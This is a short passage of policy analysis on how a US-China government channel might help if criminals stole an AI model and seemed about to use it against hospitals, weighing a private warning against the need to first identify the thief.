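The channel between the American and Chinese governments could still be useful if criminals had stolen a model and seemed about to use it against hospitals in both countries. If American officials suspected a Chinese intelligence service, a message would warn the thief, but it would also let the officials demand privately that the copying stop before anyone made a public accusation. They would therefore need at least a rough idea of who the thief was before deciding whether to use the channel.
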